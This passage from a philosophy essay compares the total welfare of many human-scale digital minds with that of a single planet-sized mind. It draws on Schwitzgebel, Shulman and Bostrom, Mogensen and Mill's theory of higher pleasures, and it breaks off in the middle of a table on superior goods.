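Many people will find the conclusion absurd, and Schwitzgebel is not sure he believes it. He says his argument may be a reason to believe it, a challenge to materialists to find a principle that would rule out consciousness in the United States, or a reason to distrust universal theories of the mind. The most useful question for judging vast minds is whether such a principle would also rule out consciousness in the mind in B.

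Some philosophers would reject the conclusion that the United States is conscious. Hilary Putnam stipulated that a creature that feels pain cannot have parts that feel pain separately, to rule out a swarm of bees feeling pain as one. Fred Dretske objected that the country's states represent things only because its citizens have conscious states of their own. Neither point counts against B if its parts aren't conscious. Kammerer's *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) also argues that materialists can avoid the conclusion. Schwitzgebel's *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* replies that Kammerer's principle may not exclude actual groups, that it makes a group's consciousness depend oddly on the internal structure of its members, and that it seems ad hoc.

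David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, an objection that might apply to B. The objection is that the country's abilities come mostly from its people's abilities, and only a little from how they are connected. If two little people sat inside an anthead and ran it by talking to each other, we would naturally say that they are conscious and the anthead is not. Many regions of B have as much computing power as a human brain, so most of B's abilities might also come from its regions. Schwitzgebel replies that ordinary minds may work like this too. A rabbit's visual system probably does most of the processing needed to spot a snake and then passes the result to the rest of the animal.

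Andy Clark holds that consciousness requires fast, high-bandwidth synchrony of the kind found in brains. Schwitzgebel thinks this can't be a general rule, because it would deny consciousness to planet-sized aliens who behaved like us but whose internal signals took hours to arrive. B might satisfy even Clark's requirement, since signals cross it quickly enough for a mind that runs at human speed, but a Jupiter-sized mind running a million times faster would not.

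A vast mind that felt nothing as a whole could still have conscious beings inside it. In *Possible Psychology of a Matrioshka Brain*, Schwitzgebel suggests that such a mind might remember its creators by emulating them. For the memory to be accurate, the emulated people couldn't know where they really were. The mind might create trillions of them, run them for a minute and end them. The description of B excludes such people, but a real planet-sized brain could contain them, and most of its happiness or suffering might be theirs.

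### Experience without a self

A vast mind might contain experiences that nobody seems to be having. Roden takes this possibility from a passing remark by Vinge, who speculated that minds very richly connected to one another might lack a self that persists through a life. In *Being No One* (2003), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that nobody has ever had or been a self. In his view, people have a model of themselves that they can't recognise as a model, so it seems to them that they are the self it portrays.

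Metzinger also thinks that human experience is centred on one body and a present moment because our senses and muscles belong to a single organism. Experience might have no such centre in a conscious gas cloud between the stars, a swarm of many moving units, or a planet-sized brain with a million bodies or none.

If a mind had no sense of self, it would be unclear how the idea of welfare applies to it, because there might be no one for whom its life goes well or badly. Roden points out that liberal ethics gives great weight to autonomy, the ability to form and revise a view of what is good and to live by it. A being without a sense of self might lack this ability, he says, and might be unable to experience itself "as having a life that might go better or worse for it".

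Even so, its experiences could be good or bad. A mouse probably never thinks of itself as having a life, but its life can still go badly. A severe migraine can drive out all thought of oneself and still be just as awful. And if Metzinger is right that there are no selves, human pain doesn't belong to a self either, but it still matters.

How much trouble this causes depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist can add up pleasant and unpleasant experiences without asking whose they are, although the total then covers experiences rather than lives. A desire-fulfilment theory requires someone whose desires last long enough to be fulfilled or frustrated. Friendship and achievement, which appear on many objective lists, also seem to require someone who has the friends or does the achieving.

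In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post about the Matrioshka brain, Roden argues that a "hyperplastic" mind, one that could understand and change any part of its own structure, would have little use for the idea of desires. The meaning of each of its internal states might depend on all the others, so a state that counted as a certain desire today could mean something else after the next change.

Roden admits that his argument is unfinished. Schwitzgebel suspects that it works against theories that beliefs are items stored in the head, but not against his own view that they are dispositions. A mind that constantly reordered its priorities might not last long, so a billion-year-old mind may be more stable than Roden's argument suggests.

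### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey by Caviola and Saad, shows what informed people think about some of these questions. They defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. As Caviola and Saad warn, the sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are plausible or important.

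The median respondent thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that someone will create them. Only 8 of the 66 who answered the question about creation put the chance below half. Respondents thought brain simulations were the type of system most likely to be capable of experience. That view is more encouraging for Future A, whose minds could be brain simulations, than for Future B.

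Most respondents thought that welfare depends on experience. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that a computer system could have welfare without any capacity for experience. Few of the answers drew on the existing literature, so Caviola and Saad caution that respondents may have underrated the arguments for this possibility.

Respondents disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives. They rated the total welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one appears, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median was 5 and the mean was 4.4, but about 20% expected the total to be negative. Optimists pointed out that designers could aim for happiness and that digital minds might be able to change whatever made them miserable. Pessimists expected designers to care mostly about usefulness, and some thought that training might involve suffering.

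Most respondents expected super-beneficiaries, minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, to have only a small share of digital welfare after ten years. The most common estimate of their share was 0% and the median was 7.5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1%. Some sceptics doubted that a mind's capacity for welfare would grow in proportion to its computing power, and others doubted that "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. Respondents who took the idea more seriously noted that even a few such minds could have most of the world's welfare, so their share might be close to nothing or nearly everything.

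## Estimating how much welfare one vast mind could have

For Future B to contain more welfare than Future A, its single mind must have over 10^16 times the welfare of one life in A. Philosophers have mostly treated beings like this as a problem for utilitarianism. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarians want the greatest total welfare, so they seem obliged to sacrifice everyone to the monster.

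Derek Parfit replied that such a creature is hard to imagine, because its life would have to be millions of times as worth living as the best human life. But he thought that very large populations, which are easy to imagine, raise a similar problem. Shulman and Bostrom answer that digital minds might outdo us in several ways, of which population size is only one, and that the problem also arises for people who reject utilitarianism. Most moral views give some weight to how much a person would benefit from aid, so a being that benefited enormously would have a strong claim to it.

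If something is hard to imagine, that is only weak evidence that it is impossible. Nobody can picture a regular polygon with a million sides well enough to tell it from one with a million and one, yet we can calculate its angles exactly because it is precisely defined. "A million times better" needs a definition too. A life of eighty million years, each as good as a good human year, arguably contains a million times the welfare of eighty such years, and no single moment of it is hard to imagine. It is much less clear what would make one hour a million times better than a very good hour. Anyone who claims that a vast mind could have such hours has to explain both what "a million times better" means and how the mind could reach that level of welfare.

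### Ways to get more welfare from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own welfare. They describe nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, and argue that having so many makes it more likely that at least one will work. Not all of them help the mind in B.

One is reproduction, since software can be copied almost at once, while a human baby takes nine months to produce and many more years to grow up. Digital minds could therefore soon outnumber people. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this confuses individual claims with collective ones. If digital minds outnumber us a million to one, most of the world's welfare may be theirs, even if each gets less welfare from a unit of electricity than a human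 would. Mathers allows that the mistake may amount to putting a subsection in the wrong place. The distinction is crucial here because Future A is the one with large numbers of minds, and large numbers don't show that any one mind could have 10^16 times a human's welfare.

Digital minds may also need fewer resources than humans. They don't need houses or medicine, and they don't age. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Mathers points out that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence for this beyond the falling price of computers. Even if they are right, lower resource needs raise the welfare of both futures, which have the same amount of power.

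Two other routes concern pleasure. Humans evolved to reproduce, not to be happy, so hunger limits how much we enjoy food, and boredom and tolerance spoil most repeated pleasures. Engineers could remove these limits and let a digital mind spend nearly all its time in states that humans reach only occasionally, which Shulman and Bostrom call hedonic skew. But if someone spends a tenth of their waking life in strong pleasure, spending all of it that way gives them only ten times as much, far less than 10^16. Mathers also suspects that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. A hedonist might not object to the repetition itself, but the mind in B could then neglect the planet-sized computer it has to maintain.

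Hedonic range is the possibility of pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary argument for it. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no meal or sex act gains it nearly as much per second. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and engineers could build minds whose pleasures match those pains. This is a good argument for pleasures as strong as human agony, but it includes no mechanism for anything far beyond that. Shulman and Bostrom say only that more extreme bliss or misery might also be possible.

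Mathers doubts that the most intense pleasure can differ between minds. It is hard to say what makes one person's pleasure more intense than another's, and on what Mathers considers one of the best answers, every mind that can feel pleasure has the same maximum. A commenter on the post suggested starting with a digital copy of a human brain and changing it in small steps, each of which clearly makes its experiences more intense, for example by making the neurons that cause pain more sensitive. This might show that the final brain suffers more than the original, but probably not how many times more. The commenter also imagined two people, one whose worst suffering is 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, and another whose worst suffering is 40 times as intense. No rescaling can make the two people equal in both their greatest pleasure and their worst suffering, and Mathers conceded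 that this probably defeats the simple version of the proposal.

If welfare is the fulfilment of desires, designers could create minds whose desires are very easy to fulfil. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Many desire theorists would deny that fulfilling this desire adds to welfare, as they do for a man's obsessive desire to count blades of grass. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers could instead choose respectable desires, such as for love and knowledge, and use few resources to fulfil them in virtual reality. But fulfilling a mind's desires easily doesn't guarantee that it has much welfare. A mind with a single, fulfilled desire has everything it wants, yet it may have less welfare than an ordinary person whose many desires are mostly fulfilled.

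Stronger desires would help more, if anyone could say what makes a desire strong. Economists represent someone's preferences with a utility function u, which gives a higher number to whatever the person prefers. Any function of the form

u′ = a × u + b, with a greater than zero,

represents the same preferences. Someone who values water at 0, tea at 1 and coffee at 2 will make exactly the same choices if we multiply all three numbers by a billion, even when the choices involve gambles. Choices therefore can't show that a vast mind wants coffee a billion times more than a human does. One could put everybody's preferences on the same scale, but then a digital thermostat might count as much as a person. One could also look at emotions and psychological complexity, which is closer to how we judge one another's desires. Mathers notes that Shulman and Bostrom mostly explain why the comparison is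 hard and give hardly any reason to expect desires of superhuman strength. This is the weakest of the nine routes.

On objective list theories, a digital mind could have more of the things on the list than any human. It could know more and pursue a project with thousands of nested sub-plans without losing interest. Shulman and Bostrom add that it could be perfectly moral from its first day and keep up more and deeper friendships for far longer than people can. Mathers replies that a good life may need a balance of goods, and that a mind designed to have the most of one might have little of the others. The mind in B, for example, lacks friendship because it is alone. There is also no agreed way to measure how many times more knowledge or achievement one life contains than another, so a list theorist who says that B's mind has a better life than ours may be unable to say whether it is 10^16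 times better.

All these routes concern how much a being can gain or lose. A super-patient is instead a being with a higher moral status than a human's. If a human and a super-patient had equally bad toothaches and there were only one painkiller, their interests would be equally strong, but the super-patient's would count for more. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks this is possible, because moral status depends on psychological capacities that could exceed ours. Others hold that humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. An evaluator who accepts Kagan's view should be careful not to count the same capacity twice. If the mind in B has more welfare because it has a greater capacity for feeling, the claim that this capacity also raises its moral status needs a separate argument. The calculations below assume that the minds in A and B have the same moral status.

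### Whether faster minds get more out of a year

Digital hardware could run a human-like mind thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than a brain. Shulman and Bostrom think we should measure such a life in subjective time, so a mind that lives through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year gets a thousand years' worth of welfare. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) state more precisely that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience.

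If Future A's power budget instead ran 10^10 minds at a million times human speed, they would experience as much subjective time in total as the minds in A, but only a millionth as much life measured by clock time.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen argues that how long a pain feels doesn't matter in itself. Mistaken beliefs about time clearly don't change how bad a pain is, since someone who has been in pain for six minutes is no better off for thinking it was five. If how long a pain feels does matter, the experience itself must differ in some way, so Mogensen examines two theories of what that difference might be.

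According to one theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up compared with events around us. This may explain why people often report that time slowed down in an emergency. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took only a few seconds. But it is hard to see why a pain should be worse just because one's thoughts are moving faster compared with outside events.

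The other theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it contains more frames. More frames would make a pain worse if there were gaps of unconsciousness between them and a faster mind had shorter gaps. If each moment of pain lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, closing the gaps completely would make the pain worse by a factor of at most

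1 + y/x.

If the moments and gaps are equally long, the factor is 2. For it to reach a million, we would have to be unconscious for all but a millionth of our waking lives. On this account, the pain is worse because it fills more clock time, so felt duration still doesn't matter in itself.

Many people find a thought experiment about simulations more convincing than either theory. In it, tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system throughout her life. After her death, engineers use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times, once in under an hour and once over several decades. Each simulated Simone has the same experiences in the same order and can't tell how fast her simulation is running, so their lives seem equally good.

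Mogensen replies that "can't tell the difference" is less clear than it sounds. To compare two experiences, we have to decide which moment of one corresponds to which moment of the other. If we match them by clock time, the fast and slow Simones have very different experiences at most moments. If we match them by subjective time, we assume what we were trying to prove. If we allow any one-to-one matching, some pains of different lengths count as indistinguishable, even though the longer one seems worse. For example, a mind with almost no memory might feel an unchanging pain for one second, while another such mind feels the same pain for two. Every moment of the shorter pain can be matched with an identical moment of the longer one by doubling the time since the pain began.

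This shows that being unable to tell two experiences apart doesn't always make them equally good or bad, but it is less damaging to the case of Simone. In a discussion of *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of the argument, a commenter pointed out that slowing a computer's clock lengthens the wait between steps without slowing the signals in its chips. If nothing is felt during the wait, a slow simulation has longer gaps but no extra pain, so by Mogensen's reasoning it should be no worse than a fast one. Whether anything is felt during the wait is another question that no theory of consciousness has settled.

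In the same summary, Mogensen gives a probability of 10–30% that animals differ in their rate of subjective experience in a way that matters morally, though he calls this figure unstable. The researcher Jason Schukraft had put it at 70%. Both estimates are about animals whose eyes and brains work at different speeds, so they are only a rough guide to minds that run a million times faster than ours.

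### How experience grows with the size of a mind

The ninth route, mind scale, bears most directly on Future B. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds ranging from the size of an insect's to ones with more computing power than the whole human population. Larger minds need more resources. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed, building huge numbers of tiny minds produces the most welfare, and if it grows faster, building a few giant ones does. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relationship between welfare and resources had a threshold or bend near our own size, which would be a suspicious coincidence. They admit that it would be less of a coincidence if our idea of welfare is tied to human life.

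They also observe that much of the human brain seems to do little for welfare. A large part of the cortex processes detailed visual information, but blind people appear to be just as aware as sighted people. A better design could presumably leave out such parts and get more welfare from the same hardware. But B's mind might also use nearly all of its hardware for work that adds nothing to its welfare.

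We can ask how experience grows with hardware only if experience has a quantity. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains in exactly the same state. He calls the view that there are two experiences Duplication, and the view that there is only one Unification. To argue for Duplication, he imagines someone who is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification were true, the copy would add no pain, so there would be no objection on grounds of suffering. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as it may well be, because every possible human brain state would then almost certainly exist somewhere already, and torturing someone would never add any pain to the world. Bostrom concludes that we should reject Unification. This supports counting similar lives separately, as we have done in Future A.

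He then asks when one experience becomes two. In his example, a computer made of copper wire is running a conscious mind. Its two halves cannot act independently, and there is one experience. Someone then slides a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and through every component, splitting the computer lengthwise into two. Both halves go on running the same program, but if one received a different input, it would now behave differently from the other. According to Duplication, there are now two experiences, although the amount of copper is the same.

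If someone doubles each component separately, and each pair's outputs join again before reaching the next pair, the computer has twice as many parts but still performs one computation. A single logic gate is much too simple to have an experience, and Bostrom concludes that this kind of doubling adds none. If the mind in B used most of its hardware for such backup components, it might have no more experience than a small mind that did the same thinking without backups. But the mind's size could still matter if its parts do different work.

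Bostrom concludes that the number of experiences need not be whole. If the insulation leaks at random, or a computer's parts follow their program only most of the time, there may be no sharp point at which an experience starts to exist. He suggests that a system might have 0.85 of an experience, which would feel exactly like a whole one. 0.85 of a pain would be less pain than a whole one in the same sense that one person's headache is less pain than two people's. If so, even an honest mind in B couldn't find out through introspection how much experience it had.

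Experiences might differ in size as well as in number and intensity. *Experience size* (Trammell 2024) argues that hedonists should take this into account. The warmth of a bath may be equally pleasant wherever you feel it, but you feel more of it when you lie in the bath up to your neck than when you dip in one foot. A mind with a million bodies might feel a million baths at once. Shulman and Bostrom use a similar idea to answer the objection that pleasure must reach a maximum once it takes up all of a mind's attention. A larger mind that was "more conscious" could contain more pleasure at that maximum. The analogy is weaker if attention works like a spotlight, because a bigger field of experience would then add little once the pleasure in the spotlight was strong enough.

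Some people think that large brains matter more because they contain many smaller minds. On this hypothesis, some groups of neurons in a human brain have experiences that the person doesn't know about, and a brain with more neurons has more of these hidden subjects. Rethink Priorities' *Do brains contain many conscious subsystems?* advises against acting on this hypothesis for now. One reason is that, under functionalism, a group of neurons has experiences only if its states have the right causes and effects, and few groups are likely to have such states, however complicated their work is. A region of a planet-sized brain could more easily have them, especially if it controlled its own machines. But its welfare would then be a reason to count the region as a separate subject, not evidence that the mind as a whole had a better life.

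### Calculating the welfare of Future B

Suppose a mind's welfare depends on its hardware as follows:

W = N^k

N is the mind's size in brain-equivalents, and k determines how quickly welfare grows with size. A human mind has N = 1, so its welfare is 1 for any k. Future A has 10^16 human minds, so its total welfare is 10^16. Future B has one mind with N = 10^16.

| k | Welfare of the mind in B | B's total compared with A's |
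|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^16 times smaller |
| 0.5 | 10^8 | 10^8 times smaller |
| 1 | 10^16 | equal |
| 1.25 | 10^20 | 10,000 times larger |

The ratio of B's welfare to A's is N^(k−1), so raising k by only 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 40. Nobody knows k anywhere near that accurately. A honeybee has about a million neurons, five orders of magnitude fewer than a human. Even if scientists could measure the welfare of every animal from bees to people, they would have to extend the curve by another sixteen orders of magnitude.

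When k is 0, a mind's size makes no difference to its welfare. *On moral scaling laws*, an essay that gives reasons for several such curves without endorsing any, treats this as the natural default for anyone who rejects the arguments for the others. It also fits Mathers's suggestion that the most intense pleasure possible is the same for all conscious minds. But k also applies to minds smaller than ours, so if k is 0, a conscious mind with a millionth of a brain-equivalent has as much welfare as a person, and the same hardware could run 10^22 of them. Someone who prefers A to B because k is 0 should prefer this world of tiny minds to either, unless some threshold of size or complexity rules them out.

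A k of 0.5 has the same difficulty in a milder form. A mind with a hundredth of a brain-equivalent would have a tenth of a human's welfare. The hardware in A could run 10^18 of these minds, for a total of 10^17, ten times A's. One reason to favour some value between 0 and 1 is that adding parts to a mind may leave each part less active or less able to affect the rest. *On moral scaling laws* also suggests that different parts may produce experiences whose value overlaps. In *Is brain size morally relevant?*, Tomasik rejects both counting all brains equally and counting them purely by size. He thinks small brains deserve more weight than their share of neurons because small animals have to use their neurons efficiently. These arguments don't favour 0.5 over other values between 0 and 1, and its main appeal is that it is halfway between ignoring size and counting it in full.

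The case for a k of 1 is that each part of a mind may contribute separately to how the whole feels. The human cortex contains many small columns of neurons with similar structures. If pleasure comes from something that happens in each column, a brain with twice as many columns has twice as much pleasure. There is also a reason to doubt that k is 0. If the minds in A were slowly connected until they became one, a k of 0 would mean that nearly all of their welfare vanished along the way, although all the hardware still worked, and it is hard to say at what point it would vanish. This is a good reason to doubt that k is 0 for minds joined in that way, but a weaker one for B, which someone might have built from scratch with parts that never had any welfare to lose.

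Those who favour a k above 1 think that experience comes from how a brain is organised, so one large brain has more of it than several small ones with the same total weight. *Super additivity of consciousness* calls it absurd to think that ten animals with 100-gram brains matter about as much as one with a 1-kilogram brain. Welfare may come from interactions between parts. If a mind has two kinds of parts, and each pair with one part of each kind adds some welfare, doubling the number of both kinds quadruples the number of pairs. That would make k equal to 2 and the mind in B worth 10^32.

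But a planet-sized brain can't connect every processor to every other one. In Zeus, Sandberg's design, each processor has only about a hundred links, so the number of links grows no faster than the number of processors. If welfare depends on direct links, k falls to 1. If indirect interactions also count, k could still exceed 1, but many of them would never affect what the mind does.

Welfare might even grow exponentially with brain size. *On moral scaling laws* describes a hypothetical case in which a brain would stay conscious if it lost any 3% of its parts, and each smaller brain that such a loss would leave is already conscious inside the whole. A brain with 100 parts contains 161,700 of these smaller brains, and one with 200 parts contains about 82 billion. If each counted fully, the welfare of the mind in B would be too large a number to write in ordinary notation. But these smaller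 brains overlap almost completely, and if we count the pain they share only once, the exponential growth disappears.

The essay also says that if k is well above 1, the best future might turn nearly all the matter within reach into a single mind and keep it mildly content for a while, even if galaxy-sized minds could have been much happier. Many people will take this as a reason to think that k can't be so high, but rejecting values for their unwelcome results would rule out every other k too. A k below 1 favours swarms of barely conscious minds, and a k of exactly 1 implies that it doesn't matter whether 10^16 people live separate lives or one mind lives alone.

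### Suffering on the same scale

The formula does not imply that a vast mind would be happy. If N^k measures how far a mind's welfare can rise above neutral, the same arguments about parts, links and size suggest that it can fall about as far below. With a k of 1.25, a mind in B that fell that far would have a welfare of −10^20, as bad as 10^20 human lives each as far below neutral as the lives in A are above it.

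The sign of the welfare therefore matters as much as its size. Suppose the mind in B has a 51% chance of a welfare of 10^20 and a 49% chance of −10^20. B's expected value is then 2 × 10^18, or 200 times A's. If the two chances are swapped, it is −2 × 10^18. Future A is less of a gamble because, if each of its 10^16 people has an independent chance of a bad life, good and bad luck almost exactly average out, whereas B has only one life. This advantage shrinks if a single cause, such as a hardware design flaw, could ruin all the lives in A together.

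There are some reasons to expect the worst states to outweigh the best. Several philosophers think the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. If badness grew with the square of intensity, a pain ten times as intense would be a hundred times as bad, and a vast mind with very intense pains could be worse off than we would estimate by scaling up human pain in proportion to intensity. Time also tends to drag when people are in pain and pass quickly when they are enjoying themselves. If felt duration matters, which Mogensen denies, an hour of pain weighs more than an equally intense hour of pleasure. But an engineered mind need not share the evolutionary history that made human pains so strong.

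Pain may not be the only thing that makes a life bad. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* notes that philosophers understand the sources of ill-being poorly, especially those other than pain and unpleasant feelings, and asks whether this prevents us from telling which lives are above neutral and which are below. A planet-sized mind might feel no pain and still have a bad life because its strongest desire was impossible to fulfil, or because it had been deceived about everything it cared about. Someone who looked only for pain would wrongly judge that life to be above neutral.

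Views about creating new lives also matter here. Shulman and Bostrom describe an asymmetric view on which we have no moral reason to create happy beings but strong reasons not to create miserable ones. On that view, we would have no moral reason to create a blissful mind in B, while a wretched one would be so bad that existing people should make large sacrifices to prevent it. Another version allows enough happy beings to offset the misery of others, as long as the total for the future stays above zero. A single super-beneficiary might then be valuable because it offset suffering elsewhere, although it would not help those who suffered.

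Bostrom and Shulman think we should try to avoid creating any mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created. A vast mind's approval would not be enough to justify creating it, because its designers could have built that approval in.

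## Asking whether there are kinds of value humans cannot have

In the calculations for Future B, a human life has a welfare of 1 and a bigger mind has some multiple of that. This works only if the mind in B has the same sorts of goods that people have. A fish can perhaps feel comfortable, but no amount of comfort would give it a sense of humour. If a vast mind has goods as far beyond us as jokes are beyond a fish, the formula leaves them out, whatever value of k we choose.

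People can easily mistake a new source of a familiar good for a new kind of good. Suppose engineers gave a woman the magnetic sense that some animals have, and she loved it. She would have a new pleasure and learn new facts, but humans already have pleasure and knowledge. A new kind of value would have to be good in itself, not because it led to goods humans already have.

### The space of modes of being

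In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom argues that human biology limits us to a "minute subspace" of the modes of being that physics allows. Some animals have sonar or can sense electricity, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to a mind that sees infrared light or picks up radio signals. Humans also have special faculties, such as humour and the appreciation of music, and there is no reason to think that these are the only possible ones. Chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand human philosophy or ambition, and we may likewise be unable to understand those of posthumans.

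*The Design Space of Minds-In-General* describes a similar map. One region contains posthuman minds, everything an enhanced human might grow into. That region lies within a larger space that also includes minds too odd to count even as posthuman. The mind in B could be one of those if someone built it from scratch.

The size of the space of possible modes of being is little evidence of how much value it contains. Most of those modes might be worthless or full of new ways to suffer, just as most possible strings of letters are gibberish. Human evolution is a better reason to expect value outside the small part of the space we occupy. Evolution kept our capacities because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and it would be a coincidence if they also gave us access to everything worth having.

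Bostrom says that if Beethoven were still alive and healthy, he might have become a rigid old grump, or he might have reached a maturity that we can barely imagine. Bostrom concludes only that there is a "serious possibility" of something very precious outside the human sphere, which is a reason to look for it. But a 250-year-old Beethoven would mostly have more of a good we already know, so the example does little to support the claim that there are new kinds of good.

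### Sandberg's steps

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg argues from history that new kinds of value might still appear. The universe began as plasma. Life came later and may have a little value in itself. Feeling followed, so the fish of the Silurian seas may already have had good and bad experiences. Justice and moral thought arrived much more recently, and some apes seem to have a primitive version, since unfair treatment annoys them. "Why does this process stop with us?" he asks. The next kind of value might appear in 100 million years and matter far more than all the earlier ones together. We could be like a primordial slime that thinks photosynthesis is the greatest value there is and doesn't know that awareness is possible.

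Three steps are few for an induction, and the first is doubtful, because it is far from obvious that a bacterium's life has any value in itself. We also choose the steps in hindsight, picking out feeling and justice because we care about them. Evolution has produced flight and echolocation too, but we don't call them new levels of value. If electric fish could do philosophy, they might include a step for sensing electricity and none for justice.

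A more serious problem is that the record is no evidence of whether more kinds of value are still to come. Beings at our stage would look back and see life, then feeling, then justice, whether justice was the last kind or ten more were to follow.

Sandberg's question still has some force. Moral thought is the step that made it possible to ask about value, so the first beings able to ask will be at that step, whether it comes early or late in the series. It would be a coincidence if that step were also the last. This is a good reason not to assume that value ends with us, although it doesn't tell us how many steps remain, and there could be none.

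The past also doesn't show that later values outrank earlier ones. Feeling seems to matter more than mere life, since hardly anyone would let a child suffer to save a colony of bacteria. But almost anyone would choose a world where everyone is happy and some people have more than they deserve over a world where everyone is in equal and constant pain, even though the world of equal pain may be more just. So only the comparison between feeling and life supports the claim that each new value outranks the last.

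Each step has also made new harms possible. The capacity to feel brought pain as well as pleasure, and only a creature with some sense of justice can feel the humiliation of being treated as if it didn't count. A further step might also bring harms we can't imagine.

### What "outrank" could mean

Saying that one good outranks another may only mean that the same amount of it is worth much more. Suppose an hour of some new good in Future B is worth a million hours of ordinary human pleasure. If all 10^16 people in Future A enjoyed themselves for one second, their pleasure would still be worth more than 300 years of the new good.

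Some philosophers mean something stronger. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, distinguish two relations between goods. A is strongly superior to B if any amount of A, however small, is better than any amount of B. A is weakly superior to B if some amount of A is better than any amount of B.

Enough of a lesser good can usually outweigh a better one. Someone who would rather spend a week in Stockholm than a week in Copenhagen will probably switch if the trip to Copenhagen is long enough. But the philosopher James Griffin thought that fifty years of a very good life, with close relationships, beauty and real accomplishment, could be better than any number of years barely worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that the two goods may still be measurable. The fifty years might have a precise value that the drab years never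 reach, however many there are.

The best-known version of the idea is in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill was a hedonist, but he thought some pleasures, such as those of the intellect, are of a higher kind than bodily ones. His test is to ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, and wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other, it is the higher pleasure.

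Crisp (1997), a guide to Mill's book, uses a story to explain why this view is attractive. You are a soul in heaven, and an angel offers you a choice of two lives on Earth. You can be the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and die at 77. Or you can be an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The angel will make the oyster's life as long as you like, and the oyster will never get bored or enjoy itself any less. If we add up pleasure over time, then even if each year of Haydn's life is a thousand times better than a year as the oyster, the oyster's total is higher after 77,000 years. Many people think that the oyster's life could never be better than Haydn's, however long it lasted.

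We may be to a vast mind what an oyster is to us. Crisp notes that "higher" is a relative term. He would prefer the taste of a good cappuccino to any amount of scratching an itch, but he wouldn't give up reading philosophy for any amount of cappuccino. Reading philosophy could in turn be a lower pleasure than something in Future B.

Mill's test is hard to apply here because no human has experienced both sides. The mind in B might be a suitable judge if it had once lived as a human, but if someone built it from scratch, it may never have enjoyed a joke or a meal. People have raised a milder form of this worry about Mill's own judges, who might be too intellectual to appreciate bodily pleasures. Crisp replies that many philosophers he knows appreciate both. A planet-sized mind is less likely to enjoy the things people enjoy, as people do. Refusing to give something up also doesn't prove its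 value, since a heroin addict may have known both heroin and friendship and still choose heroin every time. Crisp treats the judges' preferences as evidence that a pleasure is higher, not as what makes it higher.

If the mind in B had enough of a superior good, B could be better than A whatever the value of k, even if A had 10^100 people. But this requires the good to be superior when we compare whole worlds as well as when we compare single lives. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz stress that these are separate claims. Someone could think the life of B's mind is better than the longest human life and still think a world with enough human lives is better than a world with that one mind.

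Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, outlines a more moderate view, on which we can reasonably trade some mental pleasure for some bodily pleasure, but no amount of bodily pleasure would justify losing our capacity for mental pleasure altogether. On the strict view, as Crisp observes, you would keep reading philosophy for as long as you could properly enjoy it and have a gin and tonic only when you couldn't. The moderate view avoids this. It also implies that it could be reasonable to give up some of a vast mind's special good for human happiness, but not all of it for ever.

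### A sequence of small steps

Suppose that 1,000 hours of some vast mind's best experience are better than any number of hours in a warm bath. Call the vast mind's experience grade 100 and the bath grade 0, and imagine 99 grades in between, each only slightly less good than the one above it. Going down the grades, we can ask at each one whether some number of hours at that grade would be at least as good as the 1,000 hours at grade 100.

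The answer is yes at grade 100, because 1,000 hours are as good as themselves, and no at grade 0, so it has to change somewhere in between. Suppose it is yes at grade 63, where a million hours would be enough, and no at grade 62. Then a million hours at grade 63 are better than any number of hours at grade 62, even though an hour at grade 62 is almost as good as an hour at grade 63.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that every finite sequence of this kind contains such a pair if we can rank all the amounts consistently. They had already reached this result in *Millian superiorities* (2005). Anyone who finds it absurd that a tiny difference in quality could outweigh any difference in quantity has a reason to reject superior goods.

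One can accept the result by saying that superiority needn't involve a huge gap. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz illustrate this with three goods, worth 5, 3 and 2. Each extra unit of a good adds half as much as the unit before, so the total can never pass a fixed limit.

| Good | Value of one unit | Value of two units | Limit for any number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Second | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
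| Third | 2 | 3 | 4 |

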